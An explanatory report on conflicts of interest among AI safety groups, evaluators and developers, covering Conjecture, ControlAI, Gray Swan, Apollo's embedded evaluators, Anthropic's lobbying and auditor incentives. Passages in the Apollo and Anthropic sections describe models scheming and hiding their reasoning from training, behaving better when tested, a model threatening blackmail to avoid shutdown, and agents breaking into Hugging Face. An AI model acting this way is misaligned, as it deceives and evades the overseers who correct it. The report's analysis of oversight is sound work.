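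That rules out Conjecture as a major direct funder of the American organisation in 2025. It doesn't show who paid for the campaign in 2023, when the two shared the most people, or who funds Secure Future Research. The reported sum would pay for only one or two of the nine people on ControlAI's staff list in May 2026, so most of their salaries probably came from money that the entry doesn't cover.

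There is also little evidence that Conjecture and ControlAI shared premises. Conjecture had its headquarters in London, but the German entry lists only ControlAI's Washington office and doesn't show where its British staff worked in the group's first years.

It is also unclear when Conjecture and ControlAI separated. Leahy wrote in an online comment that most of the governance work he was involved in happened through ControlAI and its policy plan, *A Narrow Path*. The simplest reading is that policy work moved out of Conjecture over several years while the same few people continued to guide it.

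In autumn 2023 ControlAI campaigned against responsible scaling policies, in which a developer promises to add safeguards as its models become more capable. Anthropic had published one of the first. Leahy said such policies let politicians look as if they had acted.

One AI governance researcher accused ControlAI of misleading people about the policies. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent. ControlAI's X account quoted him as giving a one in four chance of human extinction. It used only the top of his range and replaced catastrophe with extinction, a much worse outcome.

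ControlAI also claimed that the policies let a company drop its safety promises if a rival might overtake it. The researcher pointed out that Anthropic's policy at the time allowed this only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. The researcher disclosed that Open Philanthropy funded their employer. They were undecided about whether the policies were useful, and they thought Conjecture's staff had good intentions.

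The wording supports both examples, but they don't settle the broader argument about voluntary policies, since ControlAI could be right that promises without legal force are too weak. Still, a campaign that exaggerates its opponents' statements gives officials a reason to doubt its other claims, and in 2023 some of that doubt could easily have spread to Conjecture.

### The 2023 critique

The anonymous critics had also written about Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory. They described themselves as experienced in the field and warned readers not to assume that they were unbiased. They sent Conjecture a draft before publishing. Much of the critique concerns research quality, which they thought fell below the standard of a workshop paper (a short paper presented at a conference to get early feedback). Their charges about how the company presented itself are more relevant to how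 it combined business and policy.

The first charge is that Leahy gave investors and safety researchers different accounts of the company. The critics wrote that an experienced researcher recalled him saying he would tell investors that Conjecture was very interested in making products, although its main focus was safety. They said their other sources had talked either to investors or to Conjecture leaders who had negotiated with investors. In their view, Leahy tended to tell people whatever they would find most persuasive, which made it hard to predict what he would do once investors and researchers wanted different things.

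The critics also wrote that Conjecture had overstated its standing to governments. According to their sources, its staff presented themselves as leading figures in AI safety, although many researchers in the field did not rate their work highly. The critics had heard that this was damaging officials' goodwill toward the field, and feared it would make things harder for other groups that approached the same officials later.

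All these charges of misrepresentation are based on confidential sources. The critics named no investor or official and gave no dates, and they admitted this made it hard for Conjecture to respond. The claims may be accurate, but readers can't check them, or tell whether two sources were describing the same meeting or whether a source had a grudge.

One commenter argued that someone advising a government needs to have thought hard about the problem, understand AI in general and know the range of opinion among safety researchers, but doesn't need a strong record of published research. The commenter thought Leahy did fairly well on these points, judging mainly by his talks and interviews. This answers the complaint that he lacked expertise, but not the claim that his staff exaggerated their reputation. His invitation to the summit doesn't answer that claim either, because officials might have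 invited him because they believed an exaggeration.

The critics had more public evidence for their claim that Conjecture had no clear plan for balancing profit and safety. They argued that investors with little interest in alignment would expect the company to become profitable, and they took Leahy's record at EleutherAI as a warning. EleutherAI's stated purpose was to help safety researchers by releasing large models, but the critics thought it produced little useful safety research while he helped lead it. One sponsor that gave the group computing power later sold access to EleutherAI's models. The founder of Stability AI, which raised about $100 million to build large AI models, recruited much of his first team from EleutherAI's online chat.

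The critics also cited Leahy's 2019 claim, made when he was a student working largely alone, to have reproduced OpenAI's GPT-2 language model. His version was weaker than the smallest model in the GPT-2 series. He later admitted publicly that his testing code had a flaw and that he had mixed test data with training data. The critics took this as evidence of carelessness but gave him credit for admitting the mistake.

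They advised people to choose most other AI safety organisations over Conjecture, and asked donors sympathetic to effective altruism not to fund it until its governance improved. They still considered Conjecture's contribution to the AI race far smaller than OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

### Conjecture's reply

Conjecture's leaders replied to a draft of the critique, and the critics printed the reply in full. The leaders called the critique a "hit piece, whether intentional or not" and declined to answer it point by point, saying it contained inaccuracies, attacked strategies the company had already dropped, and described private conversations too vaguely for anyone to respond. They also objected that the critics said nothing good about Leahy and used mistakes he had openly admitted as evidence of low integrity.

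The most serious complaint from Conjecture's leaders was about confidentiality. They believed that most of the critique came from the August 2022 discussions with the FTX Future Fund and its advisers, which everyone had agreed to keep private. Either someone had leaked the discussions or one of the critics had taken part in them. The leaders offered to publish the whole exchange if the others agreed, and said Conjecture had been audited more deeply than almost any other AI safety organisation. They thought it unfair that people had used this openness to portray the company as closed.

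Conjecture conceded that its research output had been weak, as it had already written publicly. It also proposed that every AI organisation answer a standard questionnaire about its plans and beliefs, and offered to debate anyone on the record.

The rest of the reply was about strategy. Conjecture had criticised effective altruist funders and leaders for supporting OpenAI and Anthropic. It had also opposed the release of GPT-4, and thought outside testing had made the model look safer than it was. Its leaders suspected that these disagreements were turning into attacks on their reputation. They said OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were building superintelligence because they wanted to, not because investors or customers demanded it. They argued that anyone who wanted to stop the race should therefore push for a ban, and that the critics were blaming the wrong company. None of the three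 companies' leaders had signed the pause letter, yet the critics recommended working for those companies' safety teams ahead of Conjecture.

The critics toned down the language, especially about Leahy, and made clearer that he had admitted the 2019 mistake. They removed one reference to a private conversation and some details of Conjecture's growth plans. But they insisted that more than 90 per cent of the critique came from public information and their own impressions, and that the claims of misrepresentation hadn't come from the 2022 discussions. They agreed with Conjecture about some of the dangers from larger developers, but thought this didn't affect their concerns about Conjecture. They turned down a debate because they didn't have time.

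Conjecture had good reason to complain about accusations it couldn't examine. But its leaders could have denied giving investors a different account of the company without knowing who had accused them, and the reply doesn't do so. The argument for a ban doesn't answer the accusation either, since a company can be right about superintelligence and still mislead its investors.

Another forum post objected to the critics' anonymity and asked them to disclose their funding, employers and conflicts of interest. The request was reasonable because Conjecture competed with other organisations for a small pool of donors and researchers, and the critics had told both groups to look elsewhere.

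### The argument over the investors

Marius Hobbhahn, who had recently founded Apollo, defended Conjecture in the comments, although he shared some of the criticisms and had doubts about cognitive emulation. He asked how the critics could know what Leahy had promised investors. Current and former staff had told him that Leahy was very direct with investors about wanting to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Hobbhahn pointed out that some backers were individuals investing their own money, who may care about more than returns. He thought those he knew of were fairly sympathetic by the standards of venture investors.

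Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, wasn't convinced, and thought it reasonable to assume that venture investors want profit unless there is evidence otherwise. Where staff and critics disagreed, he saw no strong reason to think the critics were wrong.

The critics then clarified that Leahy's pitch to investors had given the impression of a company focused mainly on products. They did not accuse him of hiding his interest in safety, which would have been almost impossible given how often he talked about it in public. They also argued that Nat Friedman was a poor fit for Conjecture, because he had expressed doubts about AI safety and strongly supported open-source AI, while the company kept much of its research secret.

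Hobbhahn replied that his sources and the critics' sources contradicted each other, and that he couldn't tell who was right. He wrote that he had no stake in defending Conjecture, though the former staff he knew probably included some who had moved to Apollo. Shah persuaded him that publicly warning people against working somewhere should require no more evidence than publicly recommending it. The critics reworded their advice to job seekers and described the few people for whom Conjecture might be the best choice.

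In this narrower form, the charge describes something that many dual-track companies could do without lying. Conjecture did plan to make products and did see them as a way to fund safety research. A founder could talk mostly about products to investors and mostly about safety research to donors. This becomes a problem when money runs short and the founders have to choose, because each audience may believe the company has promised to put its concerns first. Conjecture could have reduced this risk by giving every funder the same written statement of priorities, which critics could also have checked.

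### What became of the company and the campaign

Black resigned as a company officer on 20 December 2023, according to Endole. Conjecture filed abridged accounts that year and the next. Small British companies could use this form, which doesn't have to include sales or profit, so the public record doesn't show whether Verbalize or any later product earned much. The company was still making routine filings in October 2025.

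Five months later, Leahy announced the end of Conjecture in a retrospective on his website and said he was joining ControlAI as its US director. At least one version of ControlAI's staff list from that spring leaves him out, possibly because nobody had updated it. Conjecture may also stay on the official register of British companies for some time after its work has stopped, until someone applies to remove it or the registrar strikes it off.

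The critics had predicted that Conjecture's products might fail and that it might then turn to building larger language models. It never became a frontier developer, so what they feared most did not happen. They were more accurate about money, since the company struggled to raise more after 2022. But many start-ups fail for ordinary reasons, and neither the company's closure nor its brief filings can show whether its investors felt misled.

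ControlAI has since pursued its founders' political aims on a more lasting basis. According to ControlAI's *Andrea Miotti*, more than 100 British lawmakers support its parliamentary campaign. In January 2026 ControlAI joined the German lobbying register, naming Miotti as the only person who would speak to officials there. It had spent nothing on lobbying in Germany the year before.

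## Do safety companies lobby for rules that benefit them?

A law can create customers for a company that campaigned for it. If legislators require every large AI developer to hire an outside tester, testing companies gain buyers. A law can also burden a company's competitors more than the company itself, which economists call raising rivals' costs. Suppose a new rule costs every developer $2 million a year in staff and paperwork. That is 0.02 per cent of revenue for a developer that earns $10 billion a year, and 10 per cent for one that earns $20 million. The larger developer might support the rule even though it has to pay.

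Safety rules would benefit Apollo and Gray Swan, which test other companies' models, mainly by bringing them new customers, and Anthropic, which builds models, mainly by raising its rivals' costs. Critics of AI safety laws have accused companies of seeking both kinds of benefit, sometimes over the same bill.

### Capture, bootleggers and Baptists

Regulatory capture means that rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry rather than the public. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually end up shaping their own regulation. A few companies each have a lot to gain or lose from a rule, so they follow every draft. The total cost to the public may be larger, but it might be only a few dollars per person, so hardly anyone else reads the drafts. Capture can happen without bribes, because officials who get most of their facts from an industry may gradually come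 to see its problems as the industry does.

Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked on regulation in the US government, described in 1983 how a moral cause can help a business interest. His example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the United States. Baptist churches supported the ban on religious grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, profited from it because their legal competitors had to close. The two groups didn't have to meet, and politicians could accept support from both while giving only the Baptists' reasons in public.

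When Yandle's model is applied to AI policy, the Baptists are people who want safety rules because they fear a disaster, and the bootleggers are companies that would profit from the rules. A dual-track company may employ people with either motive, and its founder may have both. The model helps explain why some laws pass, but not whether they work. A ban on Sunday alcohol sales might reduce drunkenness no matter how much bootleggers earned from it.

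For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and three co-authors interviewed 17 policy experts about regulatory capture in American AI policy. They asked what would count as capture, which companies were influencing policy, and how they did it. The experts worried mostly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals. Experts mentioned agenda-setting, which means steering what officials discuss, in 15 of the interviews. They mentioned advocacy in 13, influence over academic researchers in ten, and control of the information that officials receive in nine. The industry's prestige and its influence on the media each came up in seven.

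The interviews record the beliefs of only 17 experts. The study also covered companies that build and use general-purpose AI, rather than the small companies that test it. But testing companies can use some of the same channels. When Apollo defines "evaluation" for a government agency or shows a minister a model that lies, it helps shape what officials know and worry about. The most likely form of capture would be rules that concentrate on the dangers Apollo tests for and neglect others, such as discrimination.

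Outsiders can't see a company's motives for supporting a rule, but they can check whether the rule would burden the company, whether knowledgeable people with no financial stake also support it, and whether the company disclosed its own stake. A company can most easily pass the first check and still benefit from the rule, because it may accept a burden that hurts its rivals more. A good rule could also fail all three checks, so they are mainly useful for deciding how much independent evidence to ask for before acting on a company's word.

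### Gray Swan and SB 1047

SB 1047 began when Scott Wiener, a California state senator, announced in 2023 that he intended to legislate on AI and asked several organisations to help with the details. One was the Center for AI Safety, a charity that Dan Hendrycks directs. The charity set up its Action Fund partly because policymakers like Wiener kept contacting it. The fund, the youth group Encode Justice and the progressive non-profit Economic Security Project Action then co-sponsored the bill, meaning that they helped to develop and promote it.

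The final bill applied to models that took more than 10^26 calculations and over $100 million to train. From 2026, their developers would have had to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. The auditor would have seen confidential documents and written a report listing any failures and assessing the developer's internal controls. The developer would then have published an edited version.

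Gray Swan announced itself on 16 July 2024, two weeks after Hendrycks testified for the bill before a judiciary committee. The next day, the technology news site Pirate Wires pointed out that he had co-founded the company, which it called an "AI safety compliance company". It argued that he could profit from a market his charity had helped to create, and could gain power over the whole industry if Gray Swan's tests became the standard for judging whether models are safe.

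Hendrycks replied that the bill required the kind of audit an accounting firm does. The auditor would check whether a developer had done what it said it had done, rather than whether its tests were any good. Hendrycks said Gray Swan did not plan to offer such audits. Pirate Wires answered that a developer would still need test results to show the auditor, and that Shade, Gray Swan's automatic testing tool, could produce them.

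Pirate Wires was right about that. The bill would have given developers another reason to buy tests, even if Gray Swan never audited anyone. But the gain would probably have been modest, because only a few developers were spending enough on training to fall under the bill, and they had their own testers. If ten of them had each spent an extra $500,000 a year on outside tests, all the testing companies together would have gained $5 million a year. Gray Swan's contract with the British government, which Pirate Wires also mentioned, was worth about £129,000, so even a share of that $5 million would have mattered to the company.

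Nine days after its launch, Gray Swan said it took no position on the bill and denied that its business depended on it. It also announced that Hendrycks would give up his whole stake, "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict", and stay on as an unpaid adviser. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that supported the bill, says he gave away about $20 million of equity in an AI company. The figure is hard to check because the company was so new that its shares had no public price.

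Selling or giving away a stake ends the owner's financial interest from that day on, but it can't show what he was thinking while the Action Fund was helping to write the bill. Hendrycks's later choices suggest that he took the criticism seriously. In November, Goldman (2024) reported in *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* that he was advising the data company Scale AI for $12 a year and Musk's xAI for $1, with no equity in either. But an adviser can be loyal to a company without owning any of it, and xAI supported SB 1047.

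His disclosure was weaker. Gray Swan was still operating in secret when he testified on 2 July, so the public couldn't have known about his stake. He may have told Wiener's staff privately, but neither the company's statement nor his published replies mention it. If he had announced the stake when he testified, Pirate Wires would have had much less to reveal.

Opponents of the bill had undisclosed interests too. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor, argued against it in a Fortune article that Nancy Pelosi cited in her own statement of opposition. According to an account quoted by Astral Codex Ten, neither mentioned that Li had founded an AI start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz, the venture firm that led much of the public campaign against the bill. Pirate Wires also has links to the industry through its founder, Mike Solana, who works for the venture firm Founders Fund.

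The facts don't fit well with other opponents' charge that the bill was a plot by the largest AI developers to burden small ones. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and it exempted any model that cost less than $100 million to train. xAI supported it, as did Anthropic after Wiener accepted some of its suggestions. The biggest developers' opposition is good evidence against such a plot, but it doesn't show whether a testing company stood to gain customers.

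Both houses passed the bill by wide margins. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, arguing that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He didn't cite Hendrycks's stake. Astral Codex Ten blames the veto on wealthy donors close to Newsom, but offers no direct evidence that they changed his mind.

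### Apollo and embedded evaluators

Apollo's case is more direct, because it has called for a service that it also intends to sell. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (July 2026) argued that outsiders should examine how a frontier model was trained as well as the finished product, and said that Apollo planned to carry out such assessments.

The safety argument starts from the limits of testing a finished model. A scheming model could pass if it judged well when to misbehave and nobody could read its reasoning clearly enough to predict what it would do in other situations. Scheming may be easier to catch in versions saved during training. A model might spend a few weeks reasoning openly about tricking its training process, then stop because training had either removed the habit or taught the model to hide it. Someone who sees only the final version can't tell which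 happened.

Engineers can also accidentally teach a model to hide its reasoning. If they notice alarming reasoning, they may train the model on examples of more acceptable reasoning. Each correction could be sensible, but after enough of them the model's reasoning may look harmless whatever the model is doing. Apollo's researchers therefore want outsiders to test saved versions of the model, inspect the training data and read a log of what the engineers noticed and changed.

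Advocates of independent assessment argue that developers should not be left to check their own models. They say a developer's staff are short of time and look first for faults that would spoil the product. Even a thorough internal check would rest on secret material, so nobody outside could verify the result, whereas an independent assessor could read the material and publish only a conclusion. Apollo Research has also warned that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave better as a result, which makes ordinary tests less informative.

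The researchers say they are "very uncertain" whether scheming is much easier to detect during training. They concede that developers understand their own training runs better than any outsider could. They also concede that nobody knows how to test correctly for the kind of model they fear, even with full access, because nobody has yet seen one outside experiments. They argue that the practice is worth establishing even if it is merely plausible that scheming is easier to catch during training.

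Around the end of September, Apollo's staff built on this argument in their posts on embedded evaluators. One post set out four claims that every safety case (a structured argument that an AI system is safe enough) has to make. On 30 September, Apollo's chief executive told a Senate subcommittee that the tools for detecting misaligned AI were getting worse. As evidence that AI was advancing faster than the ability to control it, Hobbhahn (2026), in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, cited a task in which Claude made some code three times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026.

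Assessors have a commercial interest in embedded work because it takes far more staff time than a test before release and continues for as long as the developer keeps training models. Developers also have one less reason to refuse it, because assessors can work during training without necessarily delaying a release.

Apollo also has a less obvious interest in rules, because developers may not want the assessments it hopes to sell. Its researchers doubt that assessments would appeal to developers as a way to find ordinary bugs, which developers are better at finding themselves. Outsiders are most useful for problems that a developer has little reason to look for, so demand will have to come from public pressure, industry custom or law. The researchers ask policy specialists to start working out how to introduce the assessments, though a footnote says they don't expect a legal requirement soon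 enough to rely on one.

Apollo would also benefit from being early. Assessors need access to real training runs to learn the work, but developers don't want to give access to assessors who haven't learned it. Whoever gets the first pilot projects avoids this problem and would have a large advantage over competitors if a law later required such assessments. Apollo has one of the first pilots, through its agreement with OpenAI.

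Apollo's interest doesn't make the safety argument wrong, and people without that interest have reached similar conclusions. METR, which relies on donations, proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour at OpenAI, but OpenAI agreed only to a narrower study of one large training run. METR's president, Chris Painter, testified at the same hearing as Hobbhahn and asked for more public reporting of what frontier models can do and of incidents involving them. After OpenAI announced its first embedded assessors in November, three safety researchers it had recently dismissed complained that it was giving outsiders too little access. One of them, Mikita Balesni, had worked at Apollo before joining OpenAI, so his view may not be fully independent of Apollo's.

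Experts who don't sell evaluations are less united on how well they work. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research said it is very hard to draw conclusions from tests about anything beyond the situations tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, said that results become less reliable as testers move from single models to groups of agents. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that the British government's AI Security Institute criticised research on scheming in 2025 for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. The institute had earlier paid Apollo to develop evaluations of deception. These criticisms are a reason to fund pilots and publish their methods before a law requires anyone to buy evaluations.

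Apollo's proposals probably didn't create the demand by themselves. According to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI promised embedded evaluators on 12 September, more than two weeks before Apollo's posts, and after a similar pledge by Anthropic. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and the non-profit Transluce on 16 November. Apollo is to check whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether strong tests can make them do so, whether they have tried it inside OpenAI, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

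The agreement gives Apollo much less than the "employee-equivalent" access it had called for. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that assessors can't read OpenAI's internal messages, and that Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen the relationships and that the industry has no standards for this work yet. Apollo may have accepted these terms because some access is better than none, though a company that wanted the contract and the head start might accept them too.

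### Did Anthropic use fear to win favourable rules?

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. Sacks was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, which described AI as something to be both hopeful about and afraid of.

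The accusation includes a claim about evidence and a claim about who pays. Sacks had some grounds for the first. Earlier in 2025, Anthropic had published an experiment in which its Claude Opus 4 model threatened to reveal a fictional user's affair to avoid being shut down. Transformer notes that the researchers had deliberately closed off the model's other options, and that most press coverage did not mention this. Sacks wrote that it was easy to steer a model towards a headline-making result. The researchers replied that they had wanted to show what a model might do in an extreme case. But Anthropic's own model was among those that behaved badly, and a company that only wanted to frighten the public about its competitors would be unlikely to start with an experiment on its own product.

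Whether the claim about start-ups is true depends on which laws he meant. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, the California law that Wiener wrote after the veto of SB 1047 and that Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires large frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. The strictest duties apply only to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have used more than 10^26 calculations to train a model. Nearly all start-ups fall far below these thresholds.

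Dario Amodei made this point in a published reply a week later. He also said that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no commercial sense. He wrote that Anthropic wanted one federal standard but opposed a proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years without a federal standard to replace their laws.

The reply answers the charge about SB 53 but is less complete on the wider complaint. A start-up that sells software in fifty states may have to follow many laws unrelated to frontier models, and Anthropic had argued against the proposal that would have blocked those laws. Still, legislators introduced hundreds of AI bills in 2025 on subjects such as fake images and automated hiring, and they would have introduced most of them without Anthropic's encouragement.

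SB 53 could still give Anthropic an advantage over companies its own size. Anthropic already published a safety policy and reports on its models, so complying took little extra work. In its endorsement, the company said that without such a law, developers might cut back their safety work to compete. That is an argument for raising the costs of its rivals, in this case OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, but it is also a reasonable safety argument, since a developer that takes precautions loses ground to one that doesn't. A month before the endorsement, OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they had accepted similar federal or European commitments.

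Everyone involved knew that Anthropic was an AI developer with a stake in the outcome, so disclosure wasn't much of a problem on its side. Sacks also had interests, since he co-founded the venture firm Craft Ventures, and light regulation suits the young companies that such firms invest in. His interests don't make his criticism wrong, just as Apollo's don't make its proposals wrong. Anthropic has since become much more active in politics, donating to Public First Action in 2026, which gives officials more reason to compare each law it supports with its commercial position.

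### Rules that create work for auditors

SB 53 did not require audits. Several later measures require or encourage them, and News From The States' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. Backers of audits include the companies that would be audited.

Illinois's SB 315 creates demand for audits. In California's 2025–26 session, AB 1405 as introduced would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state before they could work. SB 813 would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI systems, and a certificate would have helped the developer defend itself against lawsuits over harm the system caused. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI, supported SB 813.

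These designs would affect the market differently. Enrolment doesn't oblige anyone to buy an audit, but it may discourage the smallest auditors if the fees and paperwork are heavy. Legal protection wouldn't force developers to buy one either, but they would pay for a certificate that reduced their risk in court. They would also have a reason to choose whichever approved organisation grants certificates most easily, so a careful evaluator could lose business to a lenient one.

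On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed a law on how outside auditors should assess AI products. No other state had passed one like it, according to The Business Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. Chris Lehane, an OpenAI executive, said at around the same time that his company supported the law, and on the day Newsom signed it OpenAI also called for mandatory national safety requirements. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier, so it may prefer evaluation by a respected outside auditor to continued public distrust. Large developers can also afford audits more easily than small ones, so the law could raise rivals' costs, depending on whom it covers.

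Twenty days later, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) signed the White House accord on superintelligence with President Trump. Each promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on its safety practices. The companies that signed would buy these audits, not sell them. The accord has no legal force. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reported that Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator, said at the Senate hearing the next day that companies could stop being "morally bound". Still, evaluators did get work after the accord. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said that its November agreements with Apollo and the three others supported its commitments under the accord.

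Groups with no evident product to sell also support compulsory audits. On 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations wrote to the Senate's leaders asking for mandatory, independent audits. The signatories included Consumer Reports, Common Cause, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, which rarely campaign together. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also signed, two years after Hendrycks gave up his stake in Gray Swan, as did FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI models itself. The range of signatories is the best available evidence that the companies selling audits did not create the demand for them.

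The details still leave room for self-interest. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators objected to such ties and said that anyone embedded in a developer should do no other major business with it. This rule would be a sensible protection against bias, but it would also exclude Accenture, which is far larger than any specialist testing company and could otherwise take much of the work. Apollo might also struggle to comply, because its monitoring software depends on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

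Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, prefers to make developers pay for the harm their products cause, as other manufacturers do. This would give developers a reason to buy whatever safety work reduces accidents, and Congress wouldn't have to specify audits. But a developer couldn't compensate the victims of a large enough disaster, and some of the harms that Apollo studies would be that large.

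In July 2026, six members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, proposed requiring developers of the most powerful models to submit them for independent security audits. The Department of Commerce would accredit the auditors. This would create customers for testing companies, and the accreditation rules would determine which of them could compete. If the department asked for a long record of audits, large accounting and consulting firms would have the advantage. If it asked for experience with frontier models, Apollo, Irregular and Gray Swan would be among the few companies that qualified, and officials would probably ask them for advice on writing the rules.

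## Can a company paid by AI developers judge them impartially?

Even if Congress required frontier developers to hire accredited auditors, each developer would probably still choose its auditor and pay the fee. It could also limit what the auditor saw and hire a different one the following year. Apollo, Gray Swan and Irregular already depend on developers in these ways. Outsiders can rarely repeat a tester's work, so their trust must be based partly on whether the tester could report unwelcome findings without putting its business at risk.

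### What a harsh report could cost

An evaluator might earn $2 million a year from each of three AI developers. If its researchers reported bluntly that one developer's new model had deceived them in tests, and that developer didn't renew its contract, the evaluator would lose a third of its income. Most of its costs would be salaries, so if it was only breaking even, it would have to dismiss about a third of its staff or quickly find another customer in a market with very few.

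A manager who sees this coming can, without lying, ask for another week of checks that runs past the release date, or let the developer's staff persuade her to write "may" where her researchers wrote "does". She could defend either choice, and nobody outside would notice.

Suppose an evaluator has three developers as clients, each paying $2 million a year, and a blunt report on one of them raises the chance of losing that client by *q*. A softened report keeps the contract, but there is a chance *p* that someone exposes it and all three developers leave because a discredited tester is no use to them. The expected loss is 2*q* million dollars a year from the blunt report and 6*p* million from the softened one, so softening is more profitable whenever *p* is less than a third of *q*. If *q* is 30 per cent, for example, honesty is more profitable only if the chance of exposure is above 10 per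 cent.

This calculation leaves out a lot. For example, many evaluators took the job because they worry about AI, and a developer that wants to convince regulators may prefer a tester with a reputation for toughness. But the calculation suggests that the chance of exposure matters a great deal. That chance is probably low for AI evaluations, because developers often publish only summaries of outside tests and a second team seldom repeats the tests on the same version of a model.

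A developer can also influence the findings by limiting evaluators' access to its models. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that outside evaluators often get limited use of a model, little information about it, and days rather than weeks to test it. Apollo and the British government's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

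Testers with black-box access can only send a model questions and read its output. Grey-box access adds a partial view of its internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words. White-box access lets testers inspect all of those workings and retrain the model to see whether a hidden ability emerges. Testers with limited access and little time are more likely to miss a dangerous ability. Even if nobody softens the report, the developer can then truthfully announce that outside experts found nothing.

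Developers have ordinary reasons to limit testers' access. Testers might leak secrets, or carry know-how from one developer to a rival that also employs them, and the developer's staff have to spend time supervising them. Charnock and colleagues think that safeguards from other industries could deal with most of these problems. But an outsider can't tell whether a developer refused a particular request out of caution or because refusing was convenient.

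Individual evaluators may also hope to work for a developer one day. Celia Ford discussed this pull on outside experts in Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, a June 2026 issue of the Transformer newsletter. She noted that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much as a typical American professor in a related field, and compared the effect to the movement of staff between regulators and the industries they police. Ford was writing mainly about academics, but developers also want to hire people who know how to test models.

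### The pollution audits in Gujarat

AI evaluation is too new to have produced much evidence on this problem. The best evidence from another field comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which since 1996 has required factories likely to pollute heavily to submit yearly environmental audits. Each factory hires and pays its own auditor, who measures pollutants on three visits a year and reports to the state regulator.

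The court that created the system had included safeguards. Auditors needed a certificate that the regulator renewed every two years, and a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row. An auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose the certificate.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. They took 473 factories, most of them textile plants, in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, and randomly chose about half for the new system. The rest kept hiring and paying their own auditors.

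For the factories in the new system, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central pool. The flat fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900 at the time, was enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings were closest to the checkers' got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

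Factories in the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Auditors who charged that little probably skipped some of the measurements. Near the end of the second year, the researchers sent checkers to factories in both groups.

| What the checks found | Factory chose and paid its auditor | Researchers assigned, paid and checked the auditor |
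|---|---|---|
| Share of all readings that auditors wrongly put within the legal limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Share of auditors' particle readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Share of checkers' particle readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

Particles are the soot and dust in factory smoke. "Just under" means between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit. In the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of factories met the particle limit, while the checkers found that 59 per cent exceeded it. Auditors seem to have chosen figures that would pass without looking suspiciously good.

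The new system cut false passes by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked in both groups in the same year and reported more honestly where the researchers had assigned them, so the difference can't be due to better auditors joining the new system. Factories also responded to the new system, and about six months after the last audits their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than under the old one. The reductions came mostly from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed.

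These results are a reason to doubt that accreditation alone will keep AI auditors honest. Gujarat already had certificates, compulsory rotation and penalties, and its auditors still misreported. But Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once and couldn't separate their effects. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay helped, but that comparison wasn't randomised. The researchers also thought the measures depended on one another. For example, random assignment does little good if the fee is too low to cover the measurements.

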